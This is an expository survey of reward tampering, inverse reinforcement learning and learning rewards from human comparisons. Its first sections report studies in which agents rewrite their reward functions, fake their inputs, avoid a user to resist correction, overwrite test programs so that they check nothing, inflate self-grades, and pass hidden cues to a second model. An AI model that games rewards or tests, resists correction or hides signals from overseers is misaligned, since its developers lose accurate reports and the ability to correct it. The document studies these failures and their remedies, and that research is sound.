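Rewards usually come from a computer program that takes in data about the world and returns a number. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways for an agent to interfere with this process. It can tamper with the reward function, by changing the program or the feedback that trains it, or it can tamper with the program's inputs. A self-driving car tampers with the function if it rewrites the program so that every place counts as its destination, and with the inputs if it exploits a fault in its GPS receiver to appear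 to be at its destination.

To study the first problem, they use a grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. People want only the diamonds there. The reward at time $t$ is

$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in the area}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in the area})$$

By mistake, the program starts out rewarding rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the two $\theta$ values to 1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The agent can also switch each value between −1 and 1 by standing on a certain cell. A standard agent sets both values to 1 and collects everything.

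One remedy is for the agent to judge all future events by its current reward function. By that measure, it gains nothing from later installing a function that gives higher rewards. But changing the function would also change how the agent acts afterwards, and an agent that takes this into account has a reason to prevent the change. On the grid, it keeps away from the user and goes on collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if its current function would always guide its actions has no reason to seek or avoid changes. It doesn't avoid the user, so the user corrects the function and the agent collects diamonds.

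A second grid illustrates input tampering. The agent sees only the few cells nearest to it, and the program counts the diamonds in the agent's view of the goal area. The agent can cover its view with fake diamonds, like pictures taped to a camera lens. A possible remedy is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from its view, because the agent can still know that there are no real diamonds behind the fake ones.

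Everitt and colleagues set out what each design has to assume:

| Design | Main assumptions | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Use the current reward function and plan for changes to it | The function affects the world only through the agent's actions, depends only on the state, and gives no clue to how the world will change | The agent may resist correction |
| Use the current reward function and ignore future changes | The function affects the world only through the agent's actions and depends only on the state | The agent does not protect the function from accidents |
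| Infer the true reward from people's feedback | The designer has correctly described how the feedback depends on the true reward | The agent may dismiss a valid correction |
| Use the reward function that a safe default policy would have led to | The agent can predict what would have happened under that policy | The agent may ignore a correction that would not have occurred under that policy |
| Base the reward on the whole history of actions and observations | Some fixed rule for choosing actions reliably does the task | A suitable reward function may be very hard to write |
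| Base the reward on the agent's beliefs | The program can interpret the beliefs, and observations sometimes reveal progress on the task | The program may misread some beliefs |

The first four designs address tampering with the function, and the last two address tampering with its inputs. Designers can combine the two groups.

An agent designed to infer the true reward from feedback faces the difficulty behind the No Free Lunch theorem. It never observes the true reward, so it cannot learn from experience how feedback depends on that reward. The designer has to specify this relationship, including what feedback looks like after someone has tampered with it. The agent also has an incentive to seek more information about its goal, which could lead it to interrogate people against their will.

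The analysis concerns only whether an agent has a reason to tamper. It does not guarantee that the reward function is correct, and the agent can still exploit mistakes in it without tampering.

### Asking about one action while taking another

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, turn decoupled feedback into a training method. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It takes action $a$ and asks a supervisor to rate action $k$, then updates its policy using only the rating of $k$. The rating should account for long-term consequences, because the agent simply prefers the action with the highest rating.

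Suppose the agent can do useful work, which deserves a rating of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating. An ordinary agent receives 1 for working and 10 for pressing the button, so it learns to press the button. Now suppose the agent uses decoupled approval and takes each action half the time. The button then adds 5 to the average rating, whichever action the agent asks about. Work therefore gets an average rating of 6 and pressing the button gets 5. The difference is still 1, so the agent learns to work.

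The general proof is equally short. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the honest rating of action $k$ in state $s$, and $c$ the amount that tampering adds. A policy gradient method changes the policy $\pi$ in proportion to the rating times $\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)$, the direction that makes $k$ more probable. Because the agent draws $a$ and $k$ independently, the average change is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big]$$

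The last factor is always zero, so on average tampering has no effect on what the agent learns.

The proof requires tampering to add the same amount to every rating. If the agent could raise only the ratings for pressing the button, decoupled approval would no longer protect against tampering. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of corruption violate this condition. In their experiments in a simulated 3D environment, standard algorithms learned to tamper, while agents trained with decoupled approval did the task without tampering.

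### Tests with language models

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, looked for the same behaviour in language models by converting a set of small grid problems into text. In one problem, which involves input tampering, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes but can also stand on a cell that makes every tomato look watered. Over 100 episodes, GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.26 and a true reward of 3.41. Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged 5.01 on both, so it gained nothing from tomatoes that only looked watered.

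The prompts did not explain the goal or the reward, so a gap between the observed and true rewards doesn't prove that a model was pursuing the higher one. A high true reward can also be misleading. In a problem that tests whether an agent resists being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high true reward because it mistook the off-switch for an object to collect. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on the observed reward in some of the problems, that reward rose but the true reward did not.

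*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) tests tampering with the reward function more directly. Wu and Tang trained two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on programming problems. A solution earned 0.5 if it ran and 3 more if it passed all the tests. In one condition the models could also overwrite the program that ran the tests, although no prompt suggested it. The table shows how often the trained models rewrote the tests when they could, and how many problems they solved when they could not.

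| Model and training | Rewrote the tests | Solved the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, could overwrite tests | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4-mini, could not | 2.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, could overwrite tests | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, could not | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The models tried to rewrite the tests from the first steps, but initially their own solutions failed the new tests. They went back to solving problems honestly for a while but received little reward because the problems were hard. Then they returned to rewriting the tests and replaced them with commands that printed a message and checked nothing. When the problems were easier, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to tampering. Whether a model tampers can therefore depend on how much reward it can get honestly.

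Wu and Tang reduced the tampering by measuring a pattern of internal activity typical of taking shortcuts and cutting the reward for attempts that showed it strongly. This lowered the rates to 24.9% and 15.1%. Training without write access worked far better, and they point out that restricting access is usually simpler. They created the fault deliberately to study it, so the figures are weak evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary training.

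When the reward signal comes from the model itself, designers can't protect it by removing the model's access to it. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, had two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters do a task and then grade their own answers. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but the reward came from an outside measure of quality. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average grade for summaries exceeded their measured quality by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and by about 0.55 when it was not, so much of the overconfidence remained without the incentive. Llama-3.1-8B also wrote much worse summaries when it controlled its own reward, with a measured quality of about 0.05, compared with 0.20 for a version that never graded itself.

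The separation was possible because the researchers had an outside measure to use as the reward. When the true reward is hidden, someone has to supply such a measure. The tasks were also simple, and Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades for other reasons, such as to influence whether people deploy it.

An agent can also act early on to make a false reward available several steps later. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had a language model write tests for a programming problem and then write a program, whose reward depended on how many of those tests it passed. The tests earned a reward for being correct but not for being thorough. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its programs scored well on its own tests but badly on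 a separate set of high-quality ones.

The proposed remedy trains each step only on its own immediate reward, which may include an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The model then gets no credit for writing tests that make its next step easier. Trained this way on the same rewards, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on the separate set. In a grid problem, an ordinary agent learned to block a camera with one box so that it could score with two, and an agent trained by the new method did not.

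The method cannot prevent single-step cheating, such as writing a program that lists the expected answers. It also loses good strategies whose value the overseer doesn't recognize in advance. The overseer must judge a step without seeing its results. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with a score for the outcome after a second, frozen model finished the task. The first model learned to pass hidden cues to the second, and the cheating returned.

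## Inferring the reward from someone else's behaviour

An agent that never receives a reward signal, accurate or not, may still be able to watch someone who knows the reward. For example, a driver who stops at red lights and stays off the pavement gives evidence about what good driving is without stating it as a number. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. According to an overview on the forum LessWrong, Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, partly because people and animals have no directly visible reward function.

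The observer sees a demonstrator's states and actions but not the rewards, and usually knows the transition function or can estimate it. The main assumption is that the demonstrator knows the true reward and acts on it in a way the observer can describe. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) sets out the earliest version, in which the demonstrator acts optimally.

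### Which rewards explain the behaviour

Suppose that the reward depends only on the state and that, after relabelling, the demonstrator takes action $a_1$ everywhere. Write the rewards of all states as a vector $R$, and the transition probabilities under action $a$ as a matrix $P_a$. The demonstrator's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action $a$,

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0$$

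where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\succeq 0$ means that no entry is negative. The product $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ is the value of each state under the demonstrator's policy. The condition therefore requires $a_1$ to lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to.

If a person can go to room A or room B at every step and always goes to A, the condition reduces to $R(A) \ge R(B)$. Rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy it, but so do 0 and 0. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour.

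The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes how Ng and Russell choose among the candidate rewards. A linear programme finds the reward that makes the demonstrator's action beat the next best action by the widest margin, within a cap on the size of rewards. It also subtracts a penalty for large rewards, which pushes most of them to zero. In the two-room example with a cap of 1, a light penalty gives rewards of 1 and −1, and a heavy one gives 0 and 0. The demonstrator's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the preference for wide margins and small rewards comes from the method, not the data.

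### From demonstrations to a policy

In practice the observer has a limited number of recorded runs instead of a complete policy, and there are too many states to give each one its own reward. Ng and Russell's third algorithm represents the reward as a weighted sum of features, $R(s) = \alpha_1\phi_1(s) + \dots + \alpha_d\phi_d(s)$. For a car, one feature might be its speed and another its distance from the pavement.

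1. Start with random weights and a single random policy as the list of candidates.
2. Estimate the value of the demonstrator's policy from the recorded runs, and the value of each candidate from simulated ones.
3. Choose the weights that make the demonstrator outperform the candidates by as much as possible.
4. Find the best policy for these weights by ordinary reinforcement learning, add it to the candidates, and return to step 2.
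5. Stop after a large number of rounds.

Suppose the first weights reward only speed. Step 4 then produces a reckless driver, and in the next round step 3 has to find weights that score the demonstrator higher than that driver.

An agent can perform nearly as well as an expert without recovering the expert's reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and gives an algorithm that finds a policy with nearly the same total of each feature as the expert. Two policies with the same feature totals have the same value whatever the weights are, so this policy does nearly as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward. But the agent needs the reward itself to outperform the expert or act in a new environment.

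### Demonstrators who make random mistakes

Real people don't always take the best action. Most later methods assume that a demonstrator makes mistakes at random, and makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses action $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking $a$ and acting optimally afterwards. The number $\beta$ measures rationality. At $\beta = 0$ the demonstrator chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows, the best action becomes nearly certain. The maximum causal entropy model uses the same formula with a different $Q$:

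$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,s') + \frac{\gamma}{\beta}\log\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s',a')}\right]$$

This demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour, and allows for its own randomness when it looks ahead.

In the two-task example, a demonstrator with $\beta = 2$ picks the valuable task with probability $e^2/(e^2+1) \approx 0.88$. Each choice of A multiplies the odds in favour of world $w_A$ by $e^2 \approx 7.4$. After three choices of A, the odds are $e^6 \approx 403$ to 1, so the probability of $w_A$ is 0.9975. Over 100 rounds, an agent with no evidence earns 50 on average, one that copies a single observed choice earns 88, and one that follows the majority of three observed choices earns 96. In Bayesian IRL, Ramachandran and Amir apply the same updating to whole reward functions, which gives a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single answer.

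A demonstrator's mistakes also help the observer estimate how much better one option is than another. If a demonstrator always chooses A, the observer learns only that A is no worse than B. But if a demonstrator with $\beta = 2$ chooses A 881 times in 1,000, the difference between the rewards is about $\tfrac12\ln(881/119) = 1$. The observer must know $\beta$ to calculate this, because a demonstrator with $\beta = 20$ would choose A equally often if the difference were 0.1.

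### What demonstrations leave open

The same policies stay optimal if we multiply the reward by a positive number or add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to it for some function $\Phi$ of the state. Researchers call the second change potential shaping. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that any other change can alter the best policy in some environment.

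For example, a person walks from the bedroom through the hall to the kitchen, where the episode ends. The person may get a reward of 1 for reaching the kitchen and 0 for everything else. With $\gamma = 0.9$, potential shaping with $\Phi = 1$ in the hall and 0 elsewhere changes the rewards to 0.9 for entering the hall, 0 for going on to the kitchen, −0.1 for staying in the hall and −1 for going back. The walk has a return of 0.9 under both reward functions, and the same route is optimal. We therefore can't tell from watching the person whether the reward comes from the kitchen or from the hall.

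Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly what remains undetermined, given unlimited data and a correct model of the demonstrator.

| What the observer has | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| All optimal actions in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| The full policy of a Boltzmann or maximum-entropy demonstrator, with $\beta$ known | Potential shaping, and shifts of reward between possible next states that keep the average the same |
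| Recorded runs of such a demonstrator | The same changes, plus the reward of anything the demonstrator can't reach |
| Recorded runs of an optimal demonstrator | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal where the demonstrator goes, with almost no limits elsewhere |

The changes in the first two rows don't matter if the agent only needs an optimal policy for the same environment, but they can matter a great deal in a different one. Suppose a lever leads to the left or the right room with equal probability, and the true reward is 1 in either case. A learned reward of 100 for the left room and −98 for the right has the same average, so it fits the demonstrations equally well. If the lever in another building always leads to the right room, the two rewards differ by 99 there. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones, a reward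 that fits the old data perfectly can give the action any average reward in the new environment. The result applies to rewards that depend on the next state as well as on the action.

### The same reward under different conditions

One way to narrow the set is to watch the demonstrator under more than one set of conditions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, start from the maximum-entropy model and a reward that depends on the state and action. The observer first estimates $\pi(a \mid s)$ by counting how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state. For any function $v$ of the state, exactly one reward then produces this policy and has $v$ as its value function, which here includes the bonus for varied behaviour:

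$$R(s,a) = \frac1\beta\log\pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

The policy gives no information about $v$. With 12 states and 3 actions, there are 36 unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only 24 independent numbers because the three action probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves 12 free numbers, one value of $v$ for each state.

Rewards are hard to infer from behaviour because someone can choose an action for its immediate reward or for what it leads to. Observing a second demonstrator with the same reward but a different discount factor can distinguish these reasons. In the kitchen example, someone with a discount factor of 0 cares only about the reward from the next step. They would have no reason to prefer the hall to the bedroom if the reward came from the kitchen, but they would prefer the hall if entering it were rewarded.

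Cao and colleagues prove that observing two demonstrators identifies the reward up to an added constant if their discount factors or transition probabilities differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that this fails when shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second produces the same false reward. When a pair of environments comes close to this condition, small errors in the estimated policies lead to large errors in the inferred reward. Cao and colleagues' theorem also requires that both demonstrators have the same reward and that the observer knows their discount factors, which is more plausible for one person in two situations than for two different people.

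A single demonstrator with a deadline can sometimes be enough to infer the reward. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between identifying the total reward of each run and identifying the reward of each action in each state. If each action in a given state always has the same result, a maximum-entropy demonstrator with $\beta = 1$ follows a run $\tau$ with probability proportional to $e^{r(\tau)}$, where $r(\tau)$ is the run's total reward. The relative frequencies of two runs from the same starting state therefore give the difference between their totals. This doesn't hold in general when results are random. If the next state is completely random whatever the demonstrator does, an extra reward of 10 in one state doesn't affect behaviour, so it can't be inferred.

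To get from totals to individual rewards, the observer solves a system of equations with one equation per run, so the runs have to be varied enough. Suppose a person has to alternate between home and the office at every step. Adding $c$ to every reward at home and subtracting $c/\gamma$ from every reward at the office then changes no decision. If the person can choose to stay at home for another step, the same change can affect their decisions. Cao and colleagues extend the result of Kim and colleagues and show that a horizon of $d+1$ steps is enough to identify the reward up to a constant when the starting state allows staying put and every state is at most $d$ moves away from it. This assumes that actions are deterministic, that the reward function doesn't change over time, and that the observer knows any final reward.

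### Acting when many rewards fit

Often no second environment is available, and the agent has to act on an incomplete answer. Most methods pick one reward that fits the data and treat it as correct. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead keep the whole set $\mathcal{R}$ of rewards that fit, which they call the feasible set, and choose the output $x$ with the smallest worst-case loss:

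$$x^* \in \arg\min_x\ \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\ \mathcal{L}(r, x)$$

$\mathcal{L}(r,x)$ is the loss from choosing $x$ if $r$ is the true reward. The worst-case loss of $x^*$ measures how uninformative the data are for a given purpose. Suppose a perfect demonstrator picks task A over task B, and the observer knows only that rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the observer must choose a task, the worst-case loss is 0, because A is at least as good as B under every reward consistent with the demonstrator's choice. If the observer must estimate how much better A is, the difference could be anything from 0 to 1, so the best estimate is 0.5, which could be off by as much as 0.5.

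Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles the second kind of problem, estimating how strongly a person prefers one policy to another. It finds the smallest and largest differences in value that any feasible reward allows, and returns the midpoint. In a small test, a simulated person called Alice attached values of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to a ball, a square and a triangle on a three-lane road. Her true preference for always steering right over always steering left was 0.39. From one demonstration and five comparisons, the algorithm bounded the difference between −0.62 and 1.02. Its estimate was therefore 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. An estimate from an arbitrary feasible reward could have been wrong by up to 1.64.

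The six pieces of evidence were not enough to determine even which policy Alice preferred, and the method shows this. But its guarantee holds only if the feasible set contains the true reward, which again depends on a correct description of how Alice behaves.

### Preferences or irrationality

Suppose that in the two-task example $\beta$ is equally likely to be 2 or −2. A person with a negative $\beta$ tends to choose the option they value less. Someone who values A and has $\beta = 2$ picks A 88% of the time, and so does someone who values B and has $\beta = -2$. The probability of $w_A$ therefore stays at one half however many times the person chooses A. If the observer gives $\beta = 2$ a prior probability of 0.9, the choices can raise the probability of $w_A$ to 0.9 but never above it.

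Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, generalise this point. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's biases. For every $R$, some planner satisfies $p(R) = \pi$, where $\pi$ is the person's policy, so even an observer who knows $\pi$ perfectly can't rule out any reward function from $\pi$ alone. Unlike the ambiguities above, this one can remain however many environments the observer sees. By the No Free Lunch theorem for corrupt rewards, an agent that assumes nothing about the planner can't rule out a regret at least half as large as the worst possible.

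One might hope that the true explanation is also the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and find three absurd pairs that are about as simple as any:

- The person wants nothing and follows $\pi$ regardless.
- The person gets a reward for each action that $\pi$ recommends, and greedily maximises it.
- The person gets a penalty for each of those actions, and greedily seeks penalties.

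Any pair of a planner and a reward that fits the behaviour has to contain enough information to produce the policy $\pi$, and the simplest pairs contain almost nothing else. Reversing both the planner and the reward in any pair gives the same behaviour and needs only a slightly longer program. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a person who wants something from one who wants the opposite and always fails to get it.

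Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible explanation has to be longer, because it must record how far each decision falls short of what the person wants. They support this with examples. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's preferences would have to include such details. The simplicity results also depend on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible explanation has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the absurd explanations are simple in any reasonable language, but "reasonable" has no agreed definition.

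One objection is that people judge each other's preferences every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions. In the two-task example, the assumption that people usually choose what they value is enough, because it rules out $\beta = -2$. Asking people about their own biases is less reliable, because their answers vary with small details such as the order of the questions.

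Other researchers respond by assuming something weaker than purely random mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues that infers preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning. Another method starts from a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit systematic errors. A third treats biases as the best use of limited thinking time. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this third approach is extremely difficult in practice and assumes that people have roughly the same goals as evolution. These methods can work well where their assumptions hold. The theorem only excludes methods that also learn those assumptions from behaviour.

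### Demonstrators who are still learning

A person may also choose badly because they have not yet found out what they like. Suppose the demonstrator in the two-task example doesn't at first know which task is valuable. They choose at random, see the reward, and pick the right task from then on. If they choose B and then A, an observer who knows that they learn this way can be certain that A is valuable. An observer who assumes an experienced demonstrator with $\beta = 2$ would treat the two choices as cancelling out.

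*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies an observer who sees a learner's actions but not its rewards. The paper first assumes only that the learner's average regret falls to zero over time. The observer can then do nearly as well as the learner by predicting that the learner's latest action is the best one. If there are no states and rewards are between 0 and 1, the observer's total regret is at most 1 more than the learner's.

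But the observer can't learn the sizes of the rewards. A learner that always takes the first action has no regret whether that action is the only valuable one or all actions are equally good. A reward estimate has to be wrong in at least one of these cases, however long the observer watches.

The observer can do better if the learner makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on its current reward estimates and those estimates approach the true rewards. The observer then counts the learner's choices and infers the rewards from the counts, as in the earlier calculation with 881 choices of A. If the learner's total error grows with the square root of time, the observer's total error grows at the same rate up to a logarithmic factor, so the observer's average error goes to zero.

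The bound gets worse when the demonstrator rarely takes some action. In the two-task example, a demonstrator with $\beta = 2$ picks the worthless task 12% of the time, but one with $\beta = 10$ picks it only about once in 22,000 choices. A nearly perfect demonstrator therefore quickly reveals which task is better but takes a long time to reveal how much better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that Boltzmann rationality isn't a model of how people explore, and they leave other models of limited rationality to later work.

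### Demonstrators who see only part of the state

A demonstrator who knows the reward function may still be wrong about the situation. Suppose the person in the two-task example relies on a gauge that is right 60% of the time, reads it once, and chooses A three times. All three choices rest on the same reading, so together they give odds of only 1.5 to 1, and the probability of $w_A$ is 0.6. An observer who assumed that the person knew the answer and had $\beta = 2$ would put that probability at 0.9975. To avoid this mistake, the observer has to model what the person believes as well as what they want.

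A person's uncertainty can also make their behaviour more informative. Somebody who takes an umbrella when they are sure it will rain shows only that getting wet is at least as bad as carrying the umbrella. If they take it when the chance of rain is 20%, getting wet must be at least five times as bad. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite earlier work that found such an advantage in learning from uncertain people. The observer's view may also be incomplete, and Arora and Doshi (2018) treat this problem as a separate extension of IRL in their survey.

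### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

In the problems above, the demonstrator acts as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the person and the agent as two players in a game with a shared reward,

$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

where $a^H$ is the person's action, $a^R$ is the agent's action, and $\theta$ describes what the person wants. Both players try to maximise the same expected return, but only the person knows $\theta$. Researchers also call such problems assistance games. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that finding the best pair of strategies amounts to solving a POMDP whose hidden state includes $\theta$.

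Because the reward is shared, the person has a reason to teach the agent. Suppose that before the agent's 100 rounds of the two-task example, the person can do one task themselves, with effort that subtracts 1.5 from the reward. A person who ignored the agent would do neither task, since even the valuable one is worth only 1. The agent would then learn nothing, and the expected total would be 50. A person who takes the agent into account does the valuable task once, at a net loss of 0.5, and the agent then earns 100, for a total of 99.5.

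The agent has to expect that a person's demonstration may lose reward. If it assumed that the person was acting alone and optimally, it could not explain such a demonstration. The agent can also ask the person questions, such as which of two attempts is better. If a question reduces the reward by 5 and always gets a correct answer, asking gives a total of 95, which is much better than acting without evidence but worse than waiting for the demonstration.

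In the game, the agent still needs to know how the person's behaviour depends on $\theta$. If the person may be equally likely to demonstrate the valuable task or the worthless one, the agent learns nothing from the demonstration, even though it and the person want the same outcome.

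## Learning the reward from people's comparisons

In an assistance game, the agent can ask a person which of two attempts is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this kind of question for training. An evaluator picks the better of two recorded attempts, and the learner infers a reward function from many such choices. The evaluator doesn't have to do the task or give the attempts scores. For example, most people can tell which of two attempts looks more like a backflip, even though few could steer a simulated robot through one.

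### From comparisons to a policy

The method in its present form goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Earlier researchers had fitted rewards to people's rankings in small problems. Christiano and colleagues made the idea work for video games and simulated robots, using three processes that run side by side:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to maximise the rewards that a neural network, the reward model, predicts.
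2. The system picks pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person, who chooses the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. The system adjusts the reward model to fit all the choices so far.

The third process needs an assumption about how people choose. Let $G(\tau)$ be the total reward of a clip or a whole run $\tau$. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the evaluator prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ with probability

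$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{\beta G(\tau_1)}}{e^{\beta G(\tau_1)} + e^{\beta G(\tau_2)}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(G(\tau_1) - G(\tau_2))\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

This is a Boltzmann-rational choice between two runs. In the two-task example with $\beta = 2$, an evaluator comparing a round of task A with a round of task B prefers the valuable one with probability 0.88.

The reward model predicts a reward for every step. Adding these up gives a predicted probability $\hat P$ for every comparison, and training minimises

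$$-\sum \log \hat P(\text{preferred clip} \succ \text{other clip})$$

where a tie counts half in each direction. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they make some mistakes however obvious the answer is. They trained several reward models, averaged their predictions, and asked about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks this way of choosing questions did more harm than good.

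The clips lasted one or two seconds, and people took three to five seconds to compare a pair. Between 15 minutes and five hours of feedback was enough to learn most of the tasks, although people judged less than 1% of the agent's behaviour. New skills such as the backflip took about an hour. Collecting comparisons throughout training kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

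Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, list ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude among the systems trained with RLHF or a variation of it. One variation, direct preference optimisation, fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. This amounts to maximising an implicit reward. Developers also use ratings of single answers, labels on parts of a text and checks of individual steps in a mathematical argument. But Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe the 2017 procedure as a common way to learn rewards.

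### What comparisons determine

With unlimited data, the learner knows how often the evaluator prefers each run to each other run. Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the returns gives

$$G(\tau_1) - G(\tau_2) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2)}{1 - P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2)}$$

Comparisons therefore determine the return of every run up to one constant, and that constant doesn't change the best policy. As with demonstrations, the learner has to know $\beta$ to get the size of the differences right.

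Returns don't always determine the reward of each step. Like demonstrations, comparisons of complete runs from the same starting state can't reveal potential shaping. For example, if an evaluator compares only complete walks from the bedroom to the kitchen, the comparisons can't show whether the reward comes from the kitchen or from the hall.

Comparisons settle some questions that demonstrations leave open. In the earlier lever example, pulling the lever leads to the left or the right room with equal probability. A demonstrator chooses only whether to pull it, so rewards of 100 for the left room and −98 for the right explain the demonstrator's behaviour as well as rewards of 1 for each. An evaluator can compare a run that ended in the left room with one that ended in the right, and would overwhelmingly prefer the left room under the first pair of rewards but be indifferent under the second.

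An evaluator can also compare two failures, which a good demonstrator would rarely produce. But a demonstration shows how to do the task. If the agent never gets close to a backflip by itself, the evaluator has no good attempts to choose.

### When evaluators judge where a clip is heading

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the evaluator adds up the rewards within each clip. But someone comparing two-second clips of a robot may prefer the one where it seems about to succeed. Marklund and colleagues study an evaluator who judges a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of its final state, which is the expected reward from there under the best policy.

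Suppose the learner shows this evaluator pairs of single-move clips, with both clips in a pair starting from the same state. The evaluator's choice then depends only on the values of the two end states, $V(s_1)$ and $V(s_2)$, but the learner assumes that it depends on their rewards, $r(s_1)$ and $r(s_2)$. With enough comparisons to link all the states, the learner arrives at a reward function equal to $V$ plus a constant. This function treats reaching a state that leads to something good as good in itself. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

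Even a slight mixture can do great harm in the three-state process described earlier, where a stepping stone with reward −1 leads to a valuable goal and then a very long wait. If the goal is worth 1,000, the stepping stone's value is almost 1,000 higher than the waiting state's. Mixing 1% of value into the reward adds about 10 per step on the stepping stone, so the agent stays there forever and gets a true reward of −1 at every step. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens however small the share of value is, if the goal is worth enough and the wait is long enough.

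A similar case occurred in the game Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to climb a ladder to get a key that it needs to complete the level. Another team's agent, trained on a learned reward, climbed to the top rung and stayed there. It could keep collecting the learned reward on the ladder, whereas completing the level would have ended the game.

Potential shaping also rewards progress, but it doesn't have this effect because it subtracts a term that a learner leaves out when it mistakes value for reward. If $V$ is the potential, the agent gains $\gamma V(s')$ when it enters state $s'$ and loses $V(s)$ when it leaves state $s$. An agent that stays where it is therefore gains and loses almost the same amount on every step.

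### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Suppose the evaluator in the two-task example sees the outcomes only 20% of the time and otherwise guesses. With $\beta = 2$, they prefer the valuable task with probability $0.2 \times 0.88 + 0.8 \times 0.5 \approx 0.576$. If $p$ is this probability, each comparison raises the log-odds of the true world by an average of

$$(2p - 1)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

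Each comparison gives the learner about 1.52 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) if the evaluator always sees the outcomes, and 0.047 nats, about 33 times less, if the evaluator sees them 20% of the time. To reach odds of 1,000 to 1, the learner needs about 5 comparisons from the first evaluator and about 150 from the second.

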